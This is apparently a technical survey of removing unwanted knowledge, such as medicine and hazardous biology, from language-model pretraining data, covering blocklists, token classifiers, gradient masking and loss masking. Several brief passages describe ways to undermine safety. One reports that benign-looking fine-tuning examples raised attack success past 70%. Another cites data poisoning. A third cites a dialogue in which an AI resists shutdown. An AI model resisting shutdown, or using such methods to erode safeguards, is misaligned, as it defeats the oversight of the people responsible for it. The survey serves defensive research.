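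To see what the rule had removed, Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 excluded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine and health, or about law and politics. The remaining 69% of the documents may also include harmful text, because the list also covers hateful and obscene language, and a cluster about politics can contain a lot of both.

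Dodge and colleagues measured how strongly removal was associated with 22 kinds of reference to gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found the strongest association for sexual orientation. In a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", they judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sample was therefore the kind of text the rule was meant to remove, but a substantial share was harmless.

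They also estimated which dialect of English each document was in, using a model trained on US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The rule removed 42% of the documents that the model classed as African American English, 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may misjudge ordinary web pages, so the exact rates are doubtful, but the gap is very large. It may partly arise because the list includes a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed, so the same word can be hateful on one page and friendly on another.

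Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text, but developers still use them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists dictionaries of toxic keywords among the popular filters. Some blocklists are more careful than C4's, such as O'Brien and colleagues' list of technical terms.

C4 is good evidence against dropping a page for one word, but weaker evidence for filtering by token. Deleting only the listed words would have kept the medical and legal pages, but it would also have kept nearly all of every pornographic story, because what makes such a story pornographic isn't confined to those words. Token filters are better suited to unwanted content found in particular words and phrases, as much technical knowledge is, than to tone and attitude.

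### French in an English corpus

Researchers cannot tell from counts like these whether removing a token changes what a model can do, so they have to examine models as well as corpora. A model might learn almost nothing from a stray sentence about salmonella on a farming page, in which case a filter that misses the sentence does no harm. The model might also learn the same fact from thousands of other pages.

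An early hint that unwanted text can sit inside wanted pages came from OpenAI's GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's training text, 40 gigabytes from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages, but a language detector still found about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. Some of it was inside English pages, often with a translation beside it. In one example, a man who dislikes the word "perfume" says that the French "parfum" is somewhat better.

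The researchers then tested whether GPT-2 could translate by showing it several English sentences paired with French ones, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than word-by-word substitution from a bilingual word list. From French into English it scored 11.5, which beat several earlier systems that had also learned without translated sentence pairs. The best such system at the time scored 33.5.

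Rathi and Radford cite this result as a reason to filter by token, since a filter that removed French pages left enough French for a model to learn some of it. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The 10 megabytes may include whole French pages that the filter missed, so the fragments inside English pages may not explain the whole result. The test also supplied some French in its example pairs. French and English share many words, which helps a model that already writes good English guess at a French sentence. A comparison with a second GPT-2 trained on no French at all would have shown how much the remaining French contributed.

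The result may also be a modest success for document filtering, since removing the foreign pages left a model that was worse at writing French than a word list. Whether that counts as success depends on how much leftover ability the developer can tolerate, which may be very little for weapons knowledge.

### Influence within a single passage

Influence functions connect training text to a model's behavior more directly. They estimate how a model's weights, and therefore its outputs, would change if its developer added a given passage to the training set. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found a way to compute them for models of up to 52 billion parameters and divided each passage's influence among its tokens.

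The division is possible because the training signal from a passage, like the loss, is a sum with one term per token. To find which tokens of a passage help a model give a particular answer, Grosse and colleagues nudge the weights slightly in a direction that makes the answer more likely. They then check how much easier each token of the passage has become to predict. In the notation used for the loss,

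$$\text{influence of token } i \;\approx\; \frac{\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta') - \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)}{\alpha}$$

where $\theta'$ denotes the nudged weights and $\alpha$ is the size of the nudge. If the nudge also makes a token in the passage more likely, then training on that token would have pushed the weights in a similar direction. This formula covers a token as something for the model to predict. A token also serves as context for the tokens after it, and Grosse and colleagues compute that influence separately.

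In one test, the prompt was "Water is composed of" and the answer was "hydrogen and oxygen." The most influential passage found for the 52-billion-parameter model was about running cars on hydrogen. One sentence in it states what water is made of, while other parts discuss the price of batteries and the plumbing of fuel cells. The word "water" had the most influence as context, and "hydrogen" had the most as a token to predict. By this estimate, a few words on a page about cars can account for much of what a model learns about water from that page.

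The evidence for this variation within passages comes from a few coloured text samples, so it doesn't show how concentrated influence typically is. Grosse and colleagues also warn that influence functions poorly match the results of real retraining. The estimates describe small changes around a finished model and would miss larger reorganisations during training. They cover only some of the model's layers, and the search for influential passages covered only part of the training text.

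Influence was spread over many passages, so removing the hydrogen-car page alone would probably change very little. A filter needs to catch most of the relevant text before it is likely to have much effect.

The other finding is that larger models drew on passages with a more abstract connection to the prompt. Grosse and colleagues looked at a dialogue in which an AI assistant says it does not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a story in which an AI named Hal asks a spaceship's crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. A filter looking for text about shutting down AI systems would be unlikely to flag the desert passage.

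Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier marks tokens that carry medical knowledge, whereas they would ideally remove the tokens that improve a model's medical ability, some of which may contain no medicine. They use knowledge as a proxy for influence, and testing how good that proxy is requires training models on the filtered text.

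## Finding the tokens to remove

To train a token filter, a developer needs examples of tokens the filter should flag. Labelled documents are easy to get, because a language model can read a page and judge whether it is about medicine. Labelled tokens are much scarcer and harder to judge individually, since even "the" can be part of a medical phrase. Rathi and Radford took their labels from the internal activity of a large language model, then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce them.

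### Labels from a sparse autoencoder

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the token in its context. The individual numbers rarely correspond to anything recognisable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list in terms of a larger set of features, called latents, only a few of which are active for any one token. In its basic form it computes

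$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $z$ holds the latents, and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from them. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W_e$, $b_e$, $W_d$ and $b_d$ are learned weights. Training penalises both a poor rebuild and the use of many latents at once. As a result, many latents end up active only on one recognisable kind of text.

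Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool researchers mostly use to study how models work, to get descriptions of tokens. They took a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short explanation of each latent, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the explanations into medical and non-medical. Some medical latents covered any reference to health, while one covered only research data on the drug Galafold. After an automatic check removed latents with unreliable explanations, 600 medical latents remained.

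The labelling rule then works as follows.

1. Flag a token if at least two medical latents are 4 or more standard deviations above their mean activation.
2. Flag any token next to a flagged one if at least one medical latent has a positive activation on it.
3. Repeat step 2 until it flags nothing new.

Rathi and Radford require two latents because the explanations vary in quality and because text about biochemistry often activates a general health latent without being medical by their definition. The high cut-off, 4 standard deviations above the mean, probably helps too. If a latent is either off or on at one fixed strength, and is on for a share $p$ of tokens, its value when on is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above its mean. This reaches 4 only if $p$ is at most 1 in 17. A latent that is active on a large share of all text therefore counts only where its activation is unusually strong.

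Steps 2 and 3 extend the label from keywords to phrases, because Rathi and Radford want all of "insert the catheter" to count as medical, not only "catheter". The table applies the rule to the end of "Clean the patient's skin, then insert the catheter". It uses invented activations and treats each word as one token.

| Token | Medical latents at 4 standard deviations or more | Medical latents with any positive activation | Result |
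|---|---|---|---|
| then | 0 | 0 | Not flagged |
| insert | 0 | 1 | Flagged in the second round of spreading |
| the | 0 | 1 | Flagged in the first round of spreading |
| catheter | 3 | 5 | Flagged at the start |

If "the" had no medical activation, the spreading would stop there and "insert" would stay unflagged. Flagging the whole phrase also depends on the context before it. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activations on "insert" can reflect the earlier mentions of the patient and the skin, but not "catheter", which comes later. If a document opened with "Insert the catheter", the rule might well flag only "catheter".

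Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at the results, and they describe the labels as noisy in systematic ways. They treat the labels as a rough guide from which a classifier can learn something better, so they don't aim for perfect agreement with them.

*Surprise Masking* (2026) selects spans by their likelihood under a language model, without needing a labelled topic, and tests this on private data and recurring code patterns. Likelihood is a natural signal for phone numbers, which are almost impossible to predict, but it is less useful for separating topics, because a sentence about catheters can be as predictable as one about plumbing.

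### A classifier that reads in both directions

Rathi and Radford labelled 128,000 documents with the autoencoder, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages. From these they sampled 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, to train the classifier. Their own models used a different tokenizer from Gemma's, so they transferred the labels by flagging any of their own tokens that overlapped a flagged Gemma token.

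The classifier needs context on both sides of a token. In "The virus spread to every ward" and "The virus spread to every laptop", only the last word shows which kind of virus it is, so a left-to-right model has the same representation of "virus" in both sentences. Rathi and Radford therefore trained two language models, a left-to-right one that predicts the next token and a right-to-left one that predicts the previous token. They join the two models' activations for each token end to end, so the combined list reflects the text before and after that token.

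On top of the joined list they fit a linear probe, which is the simplest kind of classifier. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{medical}) = \sigma\!\left(w\cdot[\overrightarrow{h_i};\overleftarrow{h_i}] + b\right)$$

Here $\overrightarrow{h_i}$ and $\overleftarrow{h_i}$ are the activations for token $i$ from the two models, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting changes only $w$ and $b$, using L-BFGS, a standard algorithm for minimising smooth functions. Adjusting the language models too would give the classifier more freedom to learn accidental patterns in the labels, which is a risk when the labels are noisy.

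The table shows the probe's F1 scores with each underlying model that Rathi and Radford tried. The validation set has the same mix of papers and web pages as the training data, while the test set contains only FineWeb-Edu pages.

| Model under the probe | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| A 65-million-parameter model of the RoBERTa type, trained on FineWeb-Edu | 0.808 | 0.834 |
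| Two-directional pair, 61 million parameters each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with half its training text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The PubMed recipe at "113M" | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| The PubMed recipe at "224M" (final) | 0.856 | 0.894 |

ModernBERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in blanks, so they also use context on both sides. The table has no purely left-to-right model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much two-sided context helps. The large step from 0.834 to 0.880 came from replacing the blank-filling model with the pair, though the pair also has nearly twice as many parameters. Adding medical papers to the training text made almost no difference and slightly lowered the test score.

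Rathi and Radford filtered the pretraining text with each classifier, setting each threshold so that the classifier flagged exactly 20% of tokens, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. Filtering with the higher-F1 classifiers generally removed more medical ability for a given loss of other abilities.

### What an F1 of 0.89 means

The document classifier uses the same final pair of models and reaches 0.941 on its test set, measured over documents rather than tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the documents, while the autoencoder rule labelled the tokens, so each classifier's score depends partly on how consistent its labels were. Most pages are also easy to classify as a whole, while a token classifier has to decide where in a sentence the medical content begins.

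F1 also depends on how common the target is. Rathi and Radford give the token classifier an error rate of 11% alongside its F1 of 0.894. If both figures describe the same test set, the arithmetic implies that roughly half of the tokens in it are medical. Suppose instead that one token in five is medical, and that the classifier still misses 11% of medical tokens and wrongly flags 11% of the others. Its precision would then be

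$$\frac{0.2\times 0.89}{0.2\times 0.89+0.8\times 0.11}\approx 0.67$$

so a third of the removed tokens would be harmless. The real figure is probably better than that, because errors spread evenly at that rate would leave almost no page without a flag, and 23% of FineWeb-Edu documents have none. The errors must cluster in text that is close to medicine, such as biology.

### The cost of labelling

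A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ FLOP per token. Training takes about $6N$, because the backward pass that computes the weight changes takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. The classifier needs only forward passes, but it has to run on every token in the corpus.

The label "224M" counts only one of the final classifier's two models, so the classifier has about 448 million parameters in total and labelling takes about 0.9 billion FLOP per token. Rathi and Radford use the labels this way for their smallest pair, "61M", which they describe as two models of 61 million parameters each. The architecture they list for the 224-million-parameter model, with 14 layers and a width of 896, also fits a single model. A standard layer has about 12 times the square of the width in parameters, which gives 135 million for 14 layers, and a vocabulary of about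 100,000 tokens adds 90 million, bringing the total close to 224 million.

| | 1.8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training, per token | 10.9 billion FLOP | 420 billion FLOP |
| Labelling with the final pair | 8.2% of training | 0.21% of training |
| Labelling if 224 million covered both directions | 4.1% | 0.11% |
| Labelling with Gemma 2 9B directly | 165% | 4.3% |

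These percentages don't depend on the size of the corpus as long as the model trains on each token once. They are somewhat too high for the final pair, since looking up a token's entry in the vocabulary takes almost no compute and the probe doesn't need the models' output layers. If the vocabulary is left out of the count, labelling for the 1.8-billion-parameter model takes about 5% as much compute as training. The last row shows why Rathi and Radford used the autoencoder only on a sample. Even if Gemma stopped at layer 31, running it over the whole corpus would probably take more compute than training the model.

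The developer also has to train the pair. Rathi and Radford trained each model on four times the usual compute-optimal amount of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training the final pair took roughly $4.8\times10^{19}$ FLOP, which is 12% of the compute for a compute-optimal run at 1.8 billion parameters, a size used in the study, but less than 0.01% of the compute for a large developer's run at 70 billion.

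O'Brien and colleagues' filter added 0.83% to the compute used to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Running the token classifier over every token would add about 2.2% for the same model. O'Brien and colleagues use a blocklist first, so their own classifier has to process less than a tenth of the documents. A similar step would probably save less compute when filtering medical tokens, because they occur in most FineWeb-Edu pages.

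### Errors in the labels

Medicine is easy to label because it has a distinctive vocabulary and Gemma's autoencoder has hundreds of latents for it. A developer who wants to remove a narrower or more secret subject may have worse labels, so Rathi and Radford tested several kinds of labeling error.

They first flipped the final classifier's decisions at random, so that some medical tokens stayed in training and some harmless ones dropped out. If the classifier is right with probability $a$ and each decision flips with probability $r$, the new error rate is

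$$1-a(1-r)-r(1-a)$$

With $a=0.89$, flipping 10% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Models of up to 521 million parameters kept much more medical ability when trained on the noisier data. Additional errors did less damage the more errors the labels already had.

Random flips may weaken filtering more than a real classifier's mistakes at the same rate. They let through a sample of every medical topic, including the plainest statements of fact, while a real classifier mostly errs on borderline tokens. But a real classifier could miss one topic almost completely, which random flips never do.

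A lower threshold makes filtering stricter, which can make up for a weak classifier but also removes more useful text. Suppose a corpus has 100 million medical tokens and 900 million others. A moderate setting leaves 10 million medical tokens and 880 million others, and a strict setting leaves 1 million and 450 million. Compared with the moderate setting, the strict one leaves a tenth of the medical text and about half of the other text, from which a large enough model can still learn the other subjects. Similarly, in Rathi and Radford's runs, stricter filtering gave a better balance between medical and non-medical loss as models grew, though it also made every model worse in general.

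They conclude that even bad classifiers can be good filters if the developer has enough compute. The evidence for this is indirect, because they varied the threshold of their best classifier, not of a bad one. A bad classifier may score some medical tokens so low that even a strict threshold would leave them in.

Probes can also be trained on much cruder labels than the autoencoder's. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or whole documents, and each token inherited the label of its sentence or document. Probes trained on these labels agreed with the autoencoder's token labels only slightly less well than probes trained directly on the token labels. They were also only slightly worse as filters, although the gap grew with model size. This probably works because words like "the" are common in both medical and non-medical documents, so a simple probe can't learn to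 treat them as medical, whereas "catheter" occurs almost entirely in medical ones. This result may matter more to developers than the autoencoder method, because they wouldn't need an autoencoder with suitable latents.

The last experiment used a weak classifier to train a strong one. Rathi and Radford trained a probe on a pair of 13-million-parameter models, had it label new data, and trained a probe on the final pair with those labels. The strong classifier outperformed the weak one on tokens but was consistently worse on documents. One possible reason is that the training set holds millions of labelled tokens but only 128,000 documents, so random mistakes cancel out much more among the tokens.

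### Keeping the knowledge in removable weights

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) are less confident that imperfect labels are good enough. They argue that accurate labels are expensive, that harmless documents can contain unwanted text, and that larger models learn more from each example, so a small amount of missed text could restore a dangerous ability. They cite a study of data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. That comparison is loose, because an attacker writes such documents to have as much effect as possible, while a biology article that a filter misses was not written for that purpose.

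Their alternative, selective gradient masking, trains the model on the unwanted text but is designed to store what it learns from that text in weights the developer can delete. It is a version of gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Shilov and colleagues reserve a few components in each layer for the forget domain. In their main experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (which bring in information from other tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 units in the part that processes each token separately. They sort the text into three groups and treat each differently.

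| Text | Processing the text | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as forget domain | As usual, with all weights | Only the reserved weights |
| Confidently labelled as retain domain | With the reserved weights set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Everything else | As usual, with all weights | All weights |

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. The other weights have already been trained to work without them, so general ability should mostly survive.

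The method differs most from filtering in how it treats the unlabelled group. This group contains forget-domain text that the classifier missed, and training on that text can change any weight in the model. But once the reserved weights hold most of the model's information about biology, the model will tend to use them when it processes a missed biology article, so training on the article will tend to change them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

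Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption by measuring the size of the gradients that each kind of text produced in each group of weights without masking. Forget-domain text produced gradients mainly in the reserved weights. But both kinds of text produced gradients of similar size in the other weights, so the measurement explains only part of the method's success. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradients also matters.

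They tested the method first on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. This let them control exactly how much Spanish went unlabelled. To express the result they define leakage as

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

For a filter, leakage is always 1, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

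With perfect recall, filtering removed Spanish as well as gradient masking did. At any lower recall, gradient masking removed more, especially when the classifier caught only 40% to 80% of the Spanish. Gradient masking usually left the model somewhat worse at English. Spanish is a hard test for a filter because even 1% of a set of simple stories contains most of the common words and grammar. One percent of the medical text on the web probably covers much less of medicine.

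In the second, more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using the topics that Wikipedia's own classifier assigns to articles. A weak filter dropped biology articles, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is the share of training compute that an unfiltered model could save and still match that model's loss. A negative figure means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

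| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters improved general knowledge because the models used the freed compute on other articles. For biology, penalties of 95% and 96% correspond to compute slowdowns of 20 and 25 times, and 99% corresponds to about 100 times, although rounding alone would allow anything from 67 to 200. Gradient masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to neighbouring subjects, but the weak filter did far less damage there than either. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology, the models trained with gradient masking and the strict filter each took 350 steps to recover the knowledge, and the model trained with the weak filter took 325. They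 also repeated the filtering comparison with military history as the forget domain and found a similar pattern.

Before the reserved weights are deleted, the model could in principle serve trusted users who need the biology. This didn't work well in the main version, because even the complete model had a penalty of 85% on biology. Letting more of the weights learn from biology text reduced the penalty to 30%. Deleting the reserved weights then raised it to 88%, so this version removed less of the biology than either filter did.

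Later work applies the method to other kinds of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models that already have the hazardous knowledge. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses gradient routing during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, to collect unintended behaviour in a small set of added weights.

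Rathi and Radford and Shilov and colleagues both find that filtering works less well when the labels are less accurate, but they disagree about larger models. Rathi and Radford find that the compute slowdown grows with model size even when 11% of the labels are wrong, while Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to exploit whatever harmful text the filter misses. Both could be right, because a larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more medicine than a smaller filtered model. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters and Shilov and colleagues' largest has 254 million, so neither study reaches the sizes where this is most likely.

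Neither study compares gradient masking with token-level filtering. Shilov and colleagues' filters drop whole articles, so part of gradient masking's advantage may come from catching biology inside articles on other topics, which a token filter could also do. Rathi and Radford report a slowdown of about 30 times for document filtering and more than 7,000 times for token removal in their largest models. The two studies' subjects and model sizes differ too much for a direct comparison, but I see no reason in these figures to assume that a good token filter would do worse than gradient masking. Gradient masking looks most useful where the classifier misses a large share of the unwanted text, as it might for a subject that few people can recognise.

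### Topic and influence

Even perfect labels would only identify tokens about medicine, and some of those teach a model very little. A topic classifier removes "The patient returned to the clinic on Tuesday," although the sentence probably doesn't help a model diagnose anyone. It keeps a lesson on conditional probability because the lesson contains no medicine, even though it may help a model work out what a positive test result means.

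The clearest evidence that a text's topic doesn't always predict its influence on a model comes from safety training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues selected 100 harmless fine-tuning examples whose effect on the weights resembled that of harmful examples. Fine-tuning on them raised the success rate of attacks on the model to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions, with nothing in them for a content filter to flag.

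This result may not carry over to knowledge. A short round of fine-tuning can undo a habit of refusing, but a model can't learn the dose of a drug from a mathematics question. It has to learn facts from text that states or implies them, and such text is usually about the subject. Rathi and Radford's filters removed most of the medical ability they measured, which suggests that text about medicine and text that teaches it overlap a great deal. The overlap may be smaller for abilities that depend more on reasoning than on facts, such as planning an experiment.

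Rathi and Radford suggest filtering directly by estimated influence. With the kind of influence function that Grosse and colleagues used, this would require computing a gradient for every passage in the corpus. A gradient takes about $6N$ FLOP per token, the same as training, so using a model of the intended size would roughly double the total compute. A smaller model would need less, but Grosse and colleagues found that influence in small models depends more on shared words than on shared meaning, so its estimates might miss the same passages that a topic classifier misses. Even with perfect estimates, the lesson on conditional probability would remain a problem, because it helps with biology, engineering and much else, and a model trained without it would lose some of those abilities too.

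## What is done with a flagged token

After a classifier flags a token, the developer must decide what to do with it. During training, the model learns to predict the token from the text before it and uses the token to predict the text after it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, call these the token's target role and context role. The treatments below differ mainly in which role they change.

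### Five treatments of one sentence

Suppose a filter for medicine flags the four words in bold:

After the flood, the town gave everyone **doxycycline to prevent leptospirosis**, and the school reopened on Monday.

Doxycycline is an antibiotic, and leptospirosis is an infection that people can catch from floodwater. In the table, each word counts as one token, punctuation doesn't count, and a box marks a placeholder.

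| Treatment | What the model reads | What it learns to predict in place of the flagged words | The rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | The original sentence | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Token removal | "gave everyone ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢, and the school" | Nothing | Same words in the same positions, but with a gap before "and" |
| Span deletion | "gave everyone, and the school" | Nothing | The two halves join, and "gave" loses its object |
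| Rewriting | "gave everyone preventive medicine, and the school" | "preventive medicine" | Reads normally if the new words fit |
| Tagging | The original sentence with a tag before "doxycycline" | All four flagged words, given the tag | Unchanged apart from the tag |

Loss masking is the selected loss from the first section with the flagged tokens struck out. If $F$ is the set of flagged positions, it is a sum over the other tokens:

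$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N-|F|}\sum_{i\notin F}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

The example has 17 words, so 13 terms remain. The term for "and" still depends on everything before it, including the drug and the disease.

Token removal drops the same terms and also hides the flagged tokens from the rest of the text. Let $\bar{x}$ be a copy of the text with a placeholder at every flagged position. The loss becomes

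$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{remove}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N-|F|}\sum_{i\notin F}\log P(x_i \mid \bar{x}_{<i};\theta)$$

and differs from the masked loss only in what the model reads. Rathi and Radford tried both. They expected masking to preserve coherent context for the harmless tokens, but they worried that a model might form useful representations of the flagged ones. Removal prevents that and makes the context less coherent.

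A model can learn about a word it never has to predict, because training adjusts every weight that contributed to a counted prediction, including the weights used to process "doxycycline". In the example the effect is probably tiny, since the drug's name hardly helps to predict that a school reopened. If the next sentence were "Nobody fell ill" and the filter did not flag it, training could teach the model to represent doxycycline as something that keeps people well.

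The choice also matters when the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose it flags "doxycycline to prevent" but misses "leptospirosis". Under loss masking, the model still learns to predict "leptospirosis" after "doxycycline to prevent", which is the fact the filter was supposed to remove. Under removal, the model sees only a mention of a flood and three placeholders before "leptospirosis", so it learns only that the disease is connected with floods. Rathi and Radford's rule for spreading labels from keywords to whole phrases should make such partly flagged facts less common.

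If a filter removes every occurrence of a word, the model can learn about that word only from its pieces in other text, so it has little information about the word when a user later types it. With loss masking, the word still appears many times in the model's training input.

Deleting the span is the simplest treatment, and it saves some compute by shortening the text. It works well for whole lines, such as the cookie notices that C4's rules delete, because the rest of the page rarely depends on them. Deleting part of a sentence does more harm, because the model learns that "gave everyone, and the school" is normal English, with no sign that words are missing. Lin and colleagues warn that removing tokens may change what a text means. For example, if a filter deletes "on an empty stomach" from "Never take it on an empty stomach", the text becomes "Never take it".

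Rewriting avoids broken grammar, but a language model has to read every flagged passage and write a replacement, which takes much more compute than attaching a score. The replacement may also keep part of the unwanted content. For example, a model trained on the replacement "preventive medicine" can still learn that people can take something after a flood.

### Loss masks for quality and memorisation

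Researchers used loss masks for other purposes before they used them to remove knowledge. Lin and colleagues' Rho-1 uses one to raise quality. They first train a reference model on a small set of high-quality text. Then they compute each token's excess loss, which is its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_i) = \mathcal{L}_\theta(x_i) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(x_i)$$

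Suppose a token has a loss of 5.0 under the model in training and 1.5 under the reference model. Its excess loss of 3.5 suggests that the token can be learned but the model in training hasn't learned it yet. A stray timestamp might have losses of 9.0 and 8.8, because no model can predict it well, and a very common word might have a loss of 0.1 under both. The method keeps the tokens with the highest excess loss (60% of tokens for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 70% for one with 7 billion) and masks the rest.

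Lin and colleagues found that much of ordinary training is on tokens from which the model learns little. When they continued training a small model on mathematical web pages, the loss fell substantially on only 26% of tokens. It started low and stayed low on 51%.

After training with the mask on 15 billion tokens of this text, the 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% on nine mostly mathematical tests, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training. Part of that gain may come from the reference model, which had been trained on half a billion tokens of selected mathematics that the ordinary model never saw. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web pages instead, the gain was only 3.3 points, on a slightly different set of tests.

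Rho-1 masks tokens the same way Rathi and Radford do, but it selects them by excess loss, which does not measure how dangerous a token is. If its reference model were trained on medical text, Rho-1 would probably keep "leptospirosis", because the word is hard for an untrained model to predict and can be learned from good text.

The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024, masks tokens at random to stop a model from reciting its training text. *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2025) reports that it sharply reduced verbatim memorisation in Llama 2 models with almost no drop in performance. A model reciting a passage will probably go wrong at one of the tokens it never learned. It can still learn the facts in the passage from the other tokens, so the goldfish loss wouldn't work as a content filter.

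Kosireddy and Lucas masked chosen text while fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on company emails, 100 of which ended in an invented signature. When given the first lines of the signature, a model trained without the mask completed it in all 100 samples, while the model trained with the mask never did.

Their other experiment is more informative about filtering. They inserted an unusual three-word phrase into 100 emails and ended each of those emails with a fixed watermark sentence. The model trained with a mask on the phrase never produced it unprompted, while the model trained without the mask produced it in 6% of samples. But the masked model still learned to respond to the phrase. When the prompt contained it, the masked model added the watermark 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the unmasked one.

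Similarly, a model trained on masked medical text might never bring up doxycycline on its own but still respond sensibly when a user mentions it. This is a weakness if the developer wants to remove the knowledge, but for some purposes it is the aim. Yuan and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) as using loss masks to let a model understand high-risk text without generating it.

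Yuan and colleagues also cite a 2026 follow-up by Kosireddy and Lucas, *Loss Masking Under the Hood*, for the finding that a masked token's identity remains encoded in the model's hidden states, the activations inside its layers. Some of this is unavoidable because the model still takes the token as input. Encoding the word "doxycycline" does little harm by itself, but it would matter much more if the hidden states also encoded what the drug treats.

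### Copying from masked text

Masked text can also reduce what a model learns from the tokens after it. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, studied this in chat fine-tuning, where the loss usually covers only the assistant's reply. The user's message is then masked, so the model reads it but doesn't learn to predict it.

The OpenAI researchers planted invented secrets, such as four-digit codes, in the replies and varied whether the user's message contained the same code. When it did, the models learned to copy the code and failed to recall it once it was removed from the message, even after many repetitions in training. When the message left the code out, the models had to predict it from the surrounding text and could later recall it reliably.

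They draw conclusions only about fine-tuning, and an arbitrary code is much simpler to learn than a medical fact. If pretraining works similarly, though, loss masking has an advantage on pages that repeat a term. Suppose a filter flags the first "doxycycline" on a page and misses the second. With loss masking, the model can copy the word from the earlier mention, so it learns less about when doctors use the drug than it would with removal, which forces it to predict the word from the surrounding text.

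The opposite happened with the half-flagged phrase, where the readable words supplied the other half of the fact. Which effect is more important probably depends on whether a classifier mostly misses repeated mentions or single words inside flagged phrases.

### Tags

Tagging is the only one of the five treatments in which the model learns to produce the flagged words. It is meant to make the model associate the unwanted text with the tag, so that the model won't produce that text when the tag is absent. Yuan and colleagues list several earlier uses of tags in training text, including Korbak and colleagues' 2023 work on marking undesirable text during pretraining.

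Lee, Han and Yun (2026) apply this to hazardous biology in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the answers it must refuse to give, so they keep that knowledge in the model. They start from finished chat models and proceed in two stages.

1. They continue pretraining on a corpus of hazardous biology. Each sentence gets a hazard score, based on how far its embedding leans towards sentences about manipulating organisms and away from clinical ones. A special tag goes in front of every sentence that scores above 0.15, which covers 40.5% of the corpus.
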